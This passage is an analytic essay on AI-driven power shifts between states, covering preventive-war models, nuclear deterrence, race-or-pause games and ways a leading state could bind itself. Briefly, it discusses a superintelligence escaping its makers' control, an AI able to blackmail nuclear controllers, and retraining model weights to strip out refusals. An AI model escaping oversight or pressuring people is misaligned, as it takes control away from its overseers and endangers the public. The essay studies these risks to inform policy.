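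The model of A and B gives the same result when it has more periods. In the case where both lose little by fighting, suppose B's chance of winning falls by ten percentage points per period, from 0.5 to zero. A single fall to 0.4 would not cause a war, since the limit was 0.34, but B can foresee the later falls. After four periods its chance will be 0.1, and A could get 0.85 per period by fighting. Even if A gave B the entire prize for the first four periods, worth about 3.44, it could credibly promise no more than 0.15 per period after that, which adds about 0.98. Peace is therefore worth at most 4.42 to B, less than the 4.5 that B can expect from war now.

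Speed still makes some difference. If B's chance falls by only five points per period, a peaceful bargain becomes possible again, although B ends up just as weak. But a rate slow enough for one government may be too fast for another that looks further ahead. If the two states value next period's prize at 99 per cent of this period's, a steady fall of two points per period is enough to cause a war.

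Krainin's result therefore qualifies the claim about speed. B compares a war today with everything it expects to lose, and a fast shift is more dangerous mainly because the losses arrive soon and B discounts them less. How long the shift lasts matters at least as much. An AI lead that doubled in a year and then vanished as rivals copied the methods might do less harm to a concert than one that grew a little every year for two decades. If war is ruinous enough for both sides, and B can count on a share of what is saved by avoiding it, neither kind of shift leads to an attack.

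Because war may be delayed, a peaceful record is weak evidence that a concert will last. If the largest part of the shift is still some years off, B does better to stay at peace for now, take whatever concessions it can get and fight just before its position collapses. A concert could pass through several calm years of widening inequality while its members were only waiting. Slower AI development would not help much by itself. It would give governments time, but they would have to use that time to increase the losses a war would bring, share the gains from AI or find a way to enforce their promises.

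### What the case assumes

In the models, war settles the matter permanently, so a victory for B ends A's rise. In practice, an attack on A's data centres might delay its research by only months and leave A angry and still ahead, in which case *p* overstates what B can achieve by fighting now. B also has to foresee the shift. It cannot respond to progress that A keeps secret, though it might respond to a mistaken suspicion.

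Both models also omit potential allies of B. Other strong states might help B, which would keep *p'* high and *q* low, but B could expect little such help in a concert with only two major powers.

Much of the shift may be a choice, though the models treat it as something that happens to the two states. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts the growth of Japan and Germany in the 1980s with an Iranian decision to build nuclear weapons. The growth was gradual, both countries chose not to build powerful militaries, and the United States never treated them as security threats. An Iranian bomb would radically change Iran's relationship with the United States. An AI lead resembles both cases. General progress in computing is hard for any government to stop, but using AI systems for AI research is a decision, so A could in principle delay it or negotiate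 over it. That decision also gives B a definite moment at which to strike.

Power may also be easier to share than it is in the models. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit some of its new strength, since this may prevent an attack. European states that made conquests sometimes did this by letting their rivals make compensating gains. A leading AI power could offer chips or access to its AI models, but this would work only if A handed over enough to change *p'* and B were sure that A could not take it back.

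Treating each state as a single decision-maker probably makes the models too optimistic. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for its country if winning would help it stay in office. He also identifies a separate reason for war, which is that fighting can cost a state less than arming itself indefinitely. Even without a sudden shift, a lagging member that faced decades of ruinous spending to stay in the AI race might decide that removing the threat by force would cost less.

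The argument that the leading member would break the agreement depends most on the assumption that dominance is worth having. In the repeated game, A gets 5 in every period after a decisive advance, compared with 3 from mutual restraint. If permanent dominance were worth only 3 per period, perhaps because A had to police a hostile world, A would keep to the agreement until *q* reached about 0.89. If it were worth less than about 2.8, A would keep to the agreement even when certain of winning.

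## The case that the leading state would still gain from restraint

Even if the lagging member of a concert cannot keep up, the leading member has selfish reasons for restraint if either of two dangers is real. The first is that rivals with nuclear weapons might still be able to destroy its cities, however good its AI became. The second is that if it hurried to build the most powerful AI systems, it might lose control of them and gain nothing from being first. These dangers are reasons to doubt the pessimistic case, which depends on the assumptions that a large lead would let one state defeat its rivals with little harm to itself and that the victory would be worth having.

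### Why a lead may not bring dominance

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the security analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani pointed out that states have found it hard to impose their political wishes fully on rivals with this capability. Winter-Levy also said that deterrence does not end coercion altogether.

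James Fearon, whose earlier work explains why a lagging state might attack, doubts that AI will greatly change what a leading state can do to a nuclear-armed rival. He makes the argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the US population. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today the United States cannot safely invade North Korea and has had little success in getting it to stop its weapons programme. By the same reasoning, a state that used AI to multiply its wealth or conventional forces still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed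 rival.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger one if it cares more, and a government fighting for survival would care a great deal.

A lead could still be useful in smaller disputes. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state seize marginal territory that its rival would not risk nuclear war to keep. Nuclear weapons would therefore protect a lagging member's vital interests much better than its trade, influence or distant claims.

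### What a disarming strike would need

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicts that AI will give an advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". To gain that advantage, the leading state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons, stop the rival from ordering their use, or intercept them after launch.

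Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a strike would have to destroy almost every missile silo, mobile launcher and nuclear-armed submarine. Silos are fixed, but launchers and submarines move and hide. Fearon adds bombers, which can stay in the air, and hidden stores of bombs to load onto them. The attacker would have to hit all of these at nearly the same moment, because any weapons it missed could be used to retaliate.

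Small chances of failure add up when an attacker must destroy many weapons. Suppose the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 hidden weapons, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the chance for each weapon rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance of complete success is still about 90 per cent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since one software fault or misread signal could spare many weapons at once. Fearon stresses that nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so he does not see how even a very capable AI system could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success.

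A strike that destroyed most of a rival's nuclear arsenal might be little better than a failed one. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview summary, considers a strike that destroys 95 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal. The remaining 5 per cent (for example, 25 warheads from an arsenal of 500) could still do vast damage to the United States. Winter-Levy and Lalwani believe that most leaders would not attack without complete certainty of success, which AI cannot provide.

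That conclusion depends on leaders being cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile to a government that cares only about averages. If *π* is the probability that the strike disarms the rival completely, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of the attack itself, the prize must be worth at least

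(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

When *I* is small, the prize must be worth as much as the damage if *π* is one half, but only a nineteenth as much if *π* is 0.95. In the second case, a government that saw permanent dominance as an enormous prize might take the risk. A strike with a 95 per cent chance of destroying the whole arsenal is therefore much more dangerous to peace than one certain to destroy 95 per cent of it.

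The lagging state can also make the search harder. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, who argues that decoys and a lack of information could make it impossible to combine data from many sensors into a reliable picture, however good the computer. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist thinks AI could help states deceive one another and so act as a "fog of war machine". If submarines did become easy to find in the oceans, they could move to large lakes where an enemy's anti-submarine forces could not follow. A colleague of Fearon's suggested Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

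Instead of attacking the weapons, an attacker might disable the systems that warn of an attack and transmit the order to fire. Fearon thinks the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. The defender can disconnect the most important systems from outside networks and use random codes printed on paper. Some states also have systems designed to retaliate even if an attack disables their command networks.

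Such automatic systems could mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch, and the leading state would be among the victims. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent and suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Horowitz (2026) likewise expects nuclear states to use AI in less dangerous ways when they are more confident of their second-strike capability. The leading state therefore gains some safety by leaving its rivals' deterrents secure.

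Missile defence would have to intercept whatever survived. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Fearon replies that the lagging state could use decoys and hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the leading state or release undersea drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. A state that built perfect missile defences might therefore end up with nuclear bombs hidden in its cities, and these would be harder to monitor than missiles and perhaps easier to set off by mistake.

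### How long the weapons would take to build

A sudden lead in AI research would not immediately produce new submarines, sensors or interceptors. Fearon notes that even a brilliant design needs factories to build it, and that armed forces must learn to use what they produce. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, similarly said that AI's military impact would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorbed it. His comment to Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) appears in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders.

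Delay gives the lagging state time to respond, but that state's forces are also slow to change. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old rate. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, the science would be fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when that submarine retired. This is a thought experiment, and a state that knew how to detect submarines would still have to deploy sensors across an ocean. But it does show that slow procurement can hurt the defender as much as the attacker.

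Pimpale argues in AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leading state could then build hardware quickly and cheaply while rivals struggled to build countermeasures in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, adds that past progress was always slow enough for rivals to secure their second strikes, and that recursive improvement could make progress too fast for that. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that very fast progress could leave a state vulnerable for a time.

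The success of a disarming strike would depend on whether the leading state could improve its attack faster than its rival could adapt. Many of the rival's options, such as building decoys, moving weapons and isolating command systems, are fairly cheap and do not require advanced AI. A lead of a few months, or even a year or two, is therefore unlikely to be enough. A lead that lasted a decade and transformed the leading state's industry would be much more dangerous. As in Krainin's model of slow power shifts, how long the shift lasted could matter more than how fast it began.

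### Ways round nuclear deterrence

Cyberattack may be the fastest alternative because it needs less new hardware. A Lawfare article describes a state throwing "100 million Alan Turings" at its adversaries' cyber defences. Fearon accepts that a state that could fix all its own weaknesses while disabling its enemy's military networks would have a great conventional advantage, at least for a while. But if both sides could penetrate each other's systems, neither could be sure that a complex attack would work, which might discourage both from attacking. He admits he has no answer to an AI system that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons.

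Economic growth is a slower way for the leading state to gain influence. If it became many times richer than its rivals, it could outspend them, win over their allies and make other countries dependent on its technology. North Korea's survival suggests that wealth alone would not let the leading state overthrow a nuclear-armed government, but a great power might object to living as North Korea does. Because the leading state could gain so much influence without a war, it has less reason to threaten a rival's survival, though the rival has more reason to worry about its own long-term position.

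AI might also help invent new weapons, but to dominate a nuclear power, a state needs a weapon that prevents retaliation. Rendall and colleagues mention fears that AI could favour attackers by making new biological weapons possible. A weapon that only kills more people would not give the leading state dominance, since nuclear weapons can already devastate an enemy.

The limits on dominance protect the peace only if governments believe in them. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), suggest that the mere impression that a rival could knock out a state's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. AI also makes misjudgments of capability more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability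 as they can planes or missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

Fearon thinks a planned first strike would remain unlikely. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Then a rival that doubted its own deterrent could attack the leading state, even if the leading state correctly believed that deterrent was secure.

### Losing control of the winning system

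In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build artificial superintelligence is extremely dangerous even for the leading state if two assumptions made by the race's supporters are true. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all intellectual tasks. Supporters assume that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this.

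One danger of racing is that nuclear powers might attack preventively, because superintelligence could disarm them. A state could race without much risk of attack only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. The first contradicts the assumption that governments understand superintelligence, and a project this large would be very hard to keep secret. If rivals think they can win, the race is close and the leading state may lose it.

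The project might also escape its makers' control. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would be decisive only if it improved very fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up. The speed that would make it decisive would also leave its developers the least time to find and correct dangerous behaviour.

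Even a project that stayed under control could end democracy at home, because the few people running it would have more power than courts, legislatures or voters could check. This risk gives citizens a strong reason to oppose a race, but it may not restrain the leaders who expect to be in charge.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma rather than a Prisoners' Dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. Their argument applies only to people who accept its assumptions. A government that expected AI to bring useful military gains but not a decisive advantage could still want to stay ahead. A government that did expect a decisive advantage might think its engineers could keep the system under control.

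Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that superintelligence adds loss of control to the existing risks of an arms race, which are that a rival will overtake the leader or that the competition will start a war. A state that hoped to lead a new international hierarchy might find that an AI system was in charge instead. Rendall and colleagues also write that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States could create the competition it fears by racing first.

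They recommend that the United States improve AI safety both on its own and with others. This advice is harder to reconcile with the first of their three risks, since a state that slows down for safety is easier to overtake. It works best for a state with a comfortable lead. If state A is six months ahead of state B, it can spend several months on safety and still finish first, provided B does not speed up.

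Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has supported both American strength and slower AI development. In a 2024 essay that Katzke and Futerman quote, he called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown. The two aims are compatible if being ahead gives the leader time to be careful. But a rival would have little reason to welcome a slowdown that kept it permanently behind, and might see the slowdown as a safer way for the leader to win.

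### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to examine when states would pause out of self-interest. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

The game has two players, a leader and a laggard. Each chooses once between pausing, which means giving safety the highest priority, and racing, which brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A state that wins safely gets 1 and the other gets 1 − *W*, where *W* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much winning matters. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, whichever one caused it.

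If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/*σ*)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and *σ* measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Greater uncertainty makes a given lead count for less. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ* and *s* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, here 0.85. If *σ* is 0.1, racing multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

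Write *p* for a state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state also prefers to pause when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *p*)(1 − e^(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1.

If its rival races, the state prefers to pause only when

*C* ≥ *sW*(1 − *p*)(e^*B* − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The second threshold is higher because a state that pauses alone risks falling behind. The results below use these formulas with *σ* = 0.1 and *W* = 1, so the loser gets nothing.

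| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race if *C* is | Between these values | Both pause if *C* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | below 1.6 | either outcome is stable, depending on trust | above 8.9 |
| 73 per cent | below 2.8 | either outcome is stable, depending on trust | above 4.3 |
| 88 per cent | below 1.4 | the leader pauses and the laggard races | above 3.6 |

Between equals, a shared pause becomes possible once the gap between losing and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. It becomes the only stable outcome at 8.9 times. When the leader is far ahead, that second threshold falls to 3.6 times, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does. Pausing alone would reduce the leader's chance of winning from 88 to about 62 per cent, but it accepts this to avoid the danger of racing. The laggard is harder to restrain because it has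 less to lose from taking risks.

This reverses the result of the earlier repeated game, where a growing chance of a decisive advance tempted the leader to break the agreement. In that game, dominance posed no danger to the winner. Here the leader is likely to win anyway, so racing greatly increases the risk but barely improves its chances.

Equally capable states can sustain a shared pause when *C* is only about 0.8 if losing is less terrible, with *W* at 0.7. The same is true if *W* stays at 1 but *σ* rises to 0.2, because neither side can then be sure that racing would help it win. A leading state could therefore make its rival less willing to race by credibly promising to share the benefits of AI.

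However, the model understates what the leader would give up by pausing. In the model, when both states pause, one of them still goes on to build superintelligence, and the leader's chance of being first stays the same. A moratorium that stopped development would remove that likely win. Suppose such a ban were worth 0.5 to each state, and the leader could break it and be certain of finishing first. The leader would get 0.85 − 0.15*C* from breaking it, so it would comply only if *C* were above about 2.3. In the original model, a leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning would match a rival's pause even if a catastrophe did no harm.

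The states also choose only once, so the model cannot show what happens when a lead grows during a pause. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect that in a longer game a state would pause until extra safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival.

### When governments disagree about the danger

The 15 per cent figure comes from expert opinion, since nobody can measure the risk directly. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. A government could choose a much lower number and find respectable experts who agreed.

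In the model, the same quantity sets both the danger of racing and the speed it adds, and this choice matters a great deal. If the speed advantage stays the same but a government thinks racing carries only a 5 per cent risk, the lowest value of *C* at which equals can sustain a pause rises from 1.6 to 6.8. At a 1 per cent risk, it rises to almost 38. A government that was fairly confident in its engineers would therefore race unless it thought a catastrophe was far worse than losing.

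Disagreement is especially damaging when the laggard thinks the risk is lower. Suppose the leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning puts the risk at 15 per cent, while the laggard puts it at 5 per cent. The laggard then keeps racing until *C* reaches about 12.7, compared with 3.6 when they agreed. Throughout that range the leader would pause alone, which would make the more reckless state more likely to win.

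Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is growing. They point to open letters from researchers and to opinion polls, including one in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. They also cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since. This is good evidence that officials have heard the warnings, but weaker evidence that they would give up an advantage because of them. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's more recent statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

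Even governments that agree about the danger may race if they think their own restraint would not reduce it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a state that waits does nothing to lower the chance of catastrophe, because its rival will build the same dangerous system. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is *r* whichever state builds the system, and the loss from catastrophe is *C*. A state that races and wins can expect (1 − *r*) times the value of victory, minus *rC*. A state that waits can expect (1 − *r*) times the value of defeat, minus *rC*. Since *rC* is the same in both cases, even a very large *C* doesn't make waiting better.

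Roussel and colleagues reach a different result because a cautious leader in their game can still finish first and safely. Fear of losing control therefore restrains a leading state when its lead is long enough to allow for the extra care, or when it can count on its rival to slow down too. That fear does little to restrain a state that is only slightly ahead of a rival it does not trust.

A solution to the control problem would remove this reason for restraint. If A learned to control superintelligence and kept the method secret, it could race safely while B still risked losing control. Sharing the method would protect A from an accident in B's laboratories, but it would also make B more willing to race. The members of a concert might therefore most need an agreement on how to use superintelligence just after they learn to build it safely.

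## The case for a leading state that binds itself in advance

A leading state that has decided to hold back still has to convince the state behind it that it will. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable before it gained an overwhelming lead in AI. The promise would rule out only threats to another state's survival, which they call "trampling". They base their case on American self-interest, since a preventive attack by a near-equal would badly harm the United States even if it won the war that followed. There is some precedent for such restraint, because during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

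The promise would have to come from the government, although private companies build America's most capable AI systems. Rivals may not see much difference between the government and those companies. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

Such a promise faces two obstacles. First, AI may make today's penalties trivial, which is the commitment problem again. Losing a trillion dollars would hurt the United States now, but it might matter little if AI had multiplied the country's economy many times over. Second, a government's aims can change. New leaders take office, and existing ones may grow more ambitious once dominance is within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so a rival can learn little from officials' past behavior.

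### What a costly promise can prove

States often try to prove their intentions by making sacrifices, because words alone are easy to offer. Patell and Guest divide these costly signals into four kinds, following Quek (2021).

| Signal | When the state pays | What happens if it keeps its promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public vow that voters and foreign governments could punish it for breaking |
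| Sunk cost | Now | It has still paid | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later | It still pays | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | It gets some or all of the money back | Assets deposited with a third party |

Their appendices contain a small model of each kind. State A is about to gain a decisive lead over state B, which can attack now or wait. A may be restrained, in which case it gains nothing from dominating B, or aggressive, and B doesn't know which. Suppose each state would lose 2 in a war now, an aggressive A would gain 6 from dominating B, and B would lose 10 if dominated. If B waits and A holds back, both get 0.

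Suppose A tries to show good faith through a sunk cost, and B attacks unless A pays it. A restrained government would pay up to 2, the cost of the war it avoids. An aggressive government would pay up to 8, because it avoids the same war and also gets a chance at dominance. It will therefore copy any payment a restrained government would make, so B learns nothing. A payment of 5 would even be a bad sign, since only an aggressive government would make it. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, because A owes them whether or not it dominates B.

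A penalty that A incurs only if it breaks its word can instead remove the incentive to break it. If the penalty is 4, an aggressive A still gains 2 by dominating B, but at 6 or more it gains nothing. Both kinds of government would then make the same promise, so B still could not tell which one it faced, but it would no longer need to know. A refundable deposit of 6 has the same effect.

A larger penalty could reveal whether A's government is aggressive, but only in an unusual case. An aggressive government might fear that B would overtake A unless A used its advantage. If being overtaken were worse for it than a war, and the penalty were at least 8, the government would refuse to make the promise and accept the war.

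Changes of government make this harder. Suppose B trusts A's present leaders but thinks there is a probability *p* that they will turn aggressive or that aggressive successors will replace them. If the penalty would not stop such a government, B expects to lose 10*p* by waiting and 2 by fighting, so it waits only if *p* is at most 0.2. In general, *p* must be no more than B's loss from war divided by its loss from domination. A large enough penalty would avoid this problem by deterring such a government too, but a penalty of 6 would fail against leaders who valued dominance at 12. A therefore has to make the penalty large enough to deter the most ambitious government B can imagine.

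Reputation is unlikely to provide a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think some of the penalty would remain. A country that could outgrow its rivals peacefully might not want to rule the world as a tyrant, which in the model would reduce A's potential gain below 6. They still doubt reputation would be enough without other measures.

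### Taking the option away

If the leading state, A, cannot make domination unattractive enough, it could try to make it impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. A could build AI systems that lacked the most threatening abilities, such as designing new kinds of weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or the systems could have these abilities but refuse to use them to threaten another state's survival, even if their own government ordered it.

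Developers do not yet know how to build either kind reliably. Dangerous abilities may appear as a by-product of general progress, so developers would have to suppress them deliberately. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. Here the user would be the state that owned the system, with all the time and access it needed to get round a refusal.

B would also need proof that the AI systems it knew about were safe and that A had no others. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply retrain it to comply with requests it used to refuse. B would therefore have to keep checking that nobody had altered the systems since the last inspection. A would want to limit these inspections, because B might learn from them how to build better AI. B might also have to track large amounts of computing power inside the United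 States to rule out secret systems.

Even a system that refused to plan an attack could make discoveries that helped A carry one out. A guarantee covering every such discovery would block a great deal of useful science. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) similarly objects that American and Chinese policy statements from July 2025 both treated AI as a class of weapons to count and cap, when it is a general-purpose technology that depends on chips, factories and skilled people. This is a serious problem for any guarantee based on a list of forbidden abilities.

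AI systems also help to build their successors, so a guarantee would soon lapse unless each system refused to help build a successor that lacked it. The guarantee would have to resist changes to the system's goals, but developers need to be able to make such changes to correct mistakes. Badly chosen principles could become permanent. The guarantee would reassure B about A's intentions but increase the risk of A losing control of its AI, which would threaten both states.

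### Measures that need no new technology

The more practical measures would make a broken promise easier to see and more damaging at home. The simplest is regular diplomacy. Private assurances prove little because they are easy to give, but repeated meetings give B a chance to notice a change in A's aims. They also let A find out whether B believes A's promise. Without these meetings, A might not learn of B's doubts until B attacked.

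AI developers already publish model specifications, which describe how they want their systems to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other states' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Training can make a system more likely to follow its specification but can't guarantee that it will. The government could also require a public process for changing these documents, audits whenever anyone removed the sovereignty rule, and tight limits on access to versions without it. These steps are feasible, but a foreign government that read the public document still wouldn't know what instructions a secret military version followed.

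The United States could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Their appointment would be some evidence of the current government's aims, but they might not stay in office long, and power could change them.

Many of the weapons that rivals would fear most would probably fall under Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's rules for its most sensitive secrets. The defence secretary can waive some of the usual reporting to Congress, so that only a few members and their staff learn about a program. Patell and Guest propose that the United States end these waivers for weapons developed with AI and promise to use such weapons only in response to aggression. They warn that this could backfire by suggesting that the United States was close to having such weapons.

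Congress could also take more control over the use of force. Under the Constitution, only Congress can declare war, but presidents have ordered strikes without its approval, as in Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. The War Powers Resolution requires a president who does this to stop within 60 days unless Congress agrees. It also requires a report to Congress within 48 hours, but an attack using advanced AI might be over by then.

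Existing reform bills would not necessarily close this gap. One from 2014 would have made the president consult Congress before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A fast attack by autonomous weapons could fall outside that definition because it could end within a week and involve no service members in combat. Congress did not pass the bill, or two later ones with similar aims. Reform would also have to cover secret operations, since presidents can delay telling the intelligence committees about them or inform only eight congressional leaders.

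Such a law would reassure B only if Congress was less eager for dominance than the president. The reassurance also depends on an independent legislature, so China would find it much harder to offer if it took the lead. Patell and Guest leave open how other countries could adapt their proposals, which is a large gap in any plan for a concert because both members would need a way to bind themselves.

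### Escrow, defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest describe three stronger measures, none of which exists in the form they propose. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept these measures today.

The first is escrow, in which a neutral third party holds American assets and gives them up if the United States breaks its promise. If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait to get them back and then attack. The United States could avoid this by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and using them remotely for as long as it kept its word. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them.

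Nobody knows how large the deposit should be. An amount that the United States would agree to now might become trivial as AI made the country richer. The deposit could grow with the economy, or include things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The United States might also take its assets back by force. If the host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack on B, the United States would have to strike the host and B at once, which is harder. But the host would have to be willing to defy the most powerful state in the world.

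Active shields, an idea from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, are weapons that their owner can use only for defence. The United States would build its weapons so that they could fire only after an enemy attacked. It already puts locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, but the government can still choose to launch them. For active shields to reassure a rival state, they would have to make up most of the American arsenal, and the rival would have to know that the United States had not altered them or built other weapons.

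Each side would also have reason to deceive the weapons. The United States could fake an attack to unlock them, while B could hide a real one to keep them locked. A limit on where the weapons work is simpler, because a missile can detect its location more easily than whether a war has begun. Patell and Guest give the example of an American missile that would disable itself on entering an adversary's airspace, but it would then be useless for retaliation too. The limit suits weapons that a state needs only over its own territory, such as missile interceptors. B might still fear interceptors, because they could protect the United States from retaliation after a first strike.

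Under automatic degradation, evidence of an American first strike would trigger a penalty without a further decision. For example, a switch might cut power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a partly automatic penalty. Once a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But that penalty applied to a weaker state, whereas here the strongest state would have to build one into its own forces. A false alarm could leave it defenceless, so B would have an incentive to fake the evidence. The United States might also build new systems outside the scheme, although replacing the old ones would be expensive.

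### Why a rival's doubts help

B would have to judge whether AI could make domination possible at all, whether the United States would develop AI that capable, and whether it would then want to dominate B. Doubt about any of these makes an attack less attractive to B. These measures look weak in the hardest case because that case assumes B is sure of all three.

In the earlier example, B waits if it puts the chance of domination at 20 per cent or less. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AI could make domination possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then gain that capability, and a 70 per cent chance that the United States would use it. The overall chance is about 34 per cent, so B attacks. If new laws, appointments and public commitments reduced the last figure to 40 per cent, the overall chance would fall to just under 20 per cent, and B would wait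 even if it was not convinced that the United States was harmless.

B might also expect any American advantage to be temporary. If it thought it could catch up in five years, a promise that held for five years would be enough. Escrow with a fixed return date would then be more useful than it first appears, as long as the date fell well after the United States gained its lead. The two countries could use the time to negotiate, or B could restore some balance through its own AI development.

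This is the strongest part of the case for binding, but it applies best early in a lead. As American AI improved, B would become more confident that domination was possible and that the United States could achieve it. If B put both chances at 95 per cent, it would wait only if it thought the chance of American aggression was about 22 per cent or less. The United States would therefore have to strengthen its commitments as its lead grew, just when an ambitious government would be most tempted to weaken them.

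### Reassurance without a guarantee

Other work from 2026 relies less on proof of good intentions. In the RAND Corporation essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He does not expect the promise to hold by itself, because the two countries trust each other too little. He would support it with good intelligence on the other side's progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience, which means protecting AI infrastructure and the rest of society so that no attack could succeed easily.

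Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so he doubts that either country will ever have a single moment when it could impose its will. Such gradual progress would let each side watch the other and adjust. But if he is wrong, the promise he proposes would require the lagging state to give up its last chance to act.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience. They propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim neither to win the race nor to slow it, and their strategy has the advantage that it does not depend on a rival's trust.

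Making AI infrastructure more resilient can make it harder to reassure B, however. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the infrastructure to protect them from attack, but the guarantees that Patell and Guest describe would require B to be confident that there were no secret data centres. A hardened, hidden AI programme might convince B that an attack would fail, but also that the leading state was preparing to break its word.

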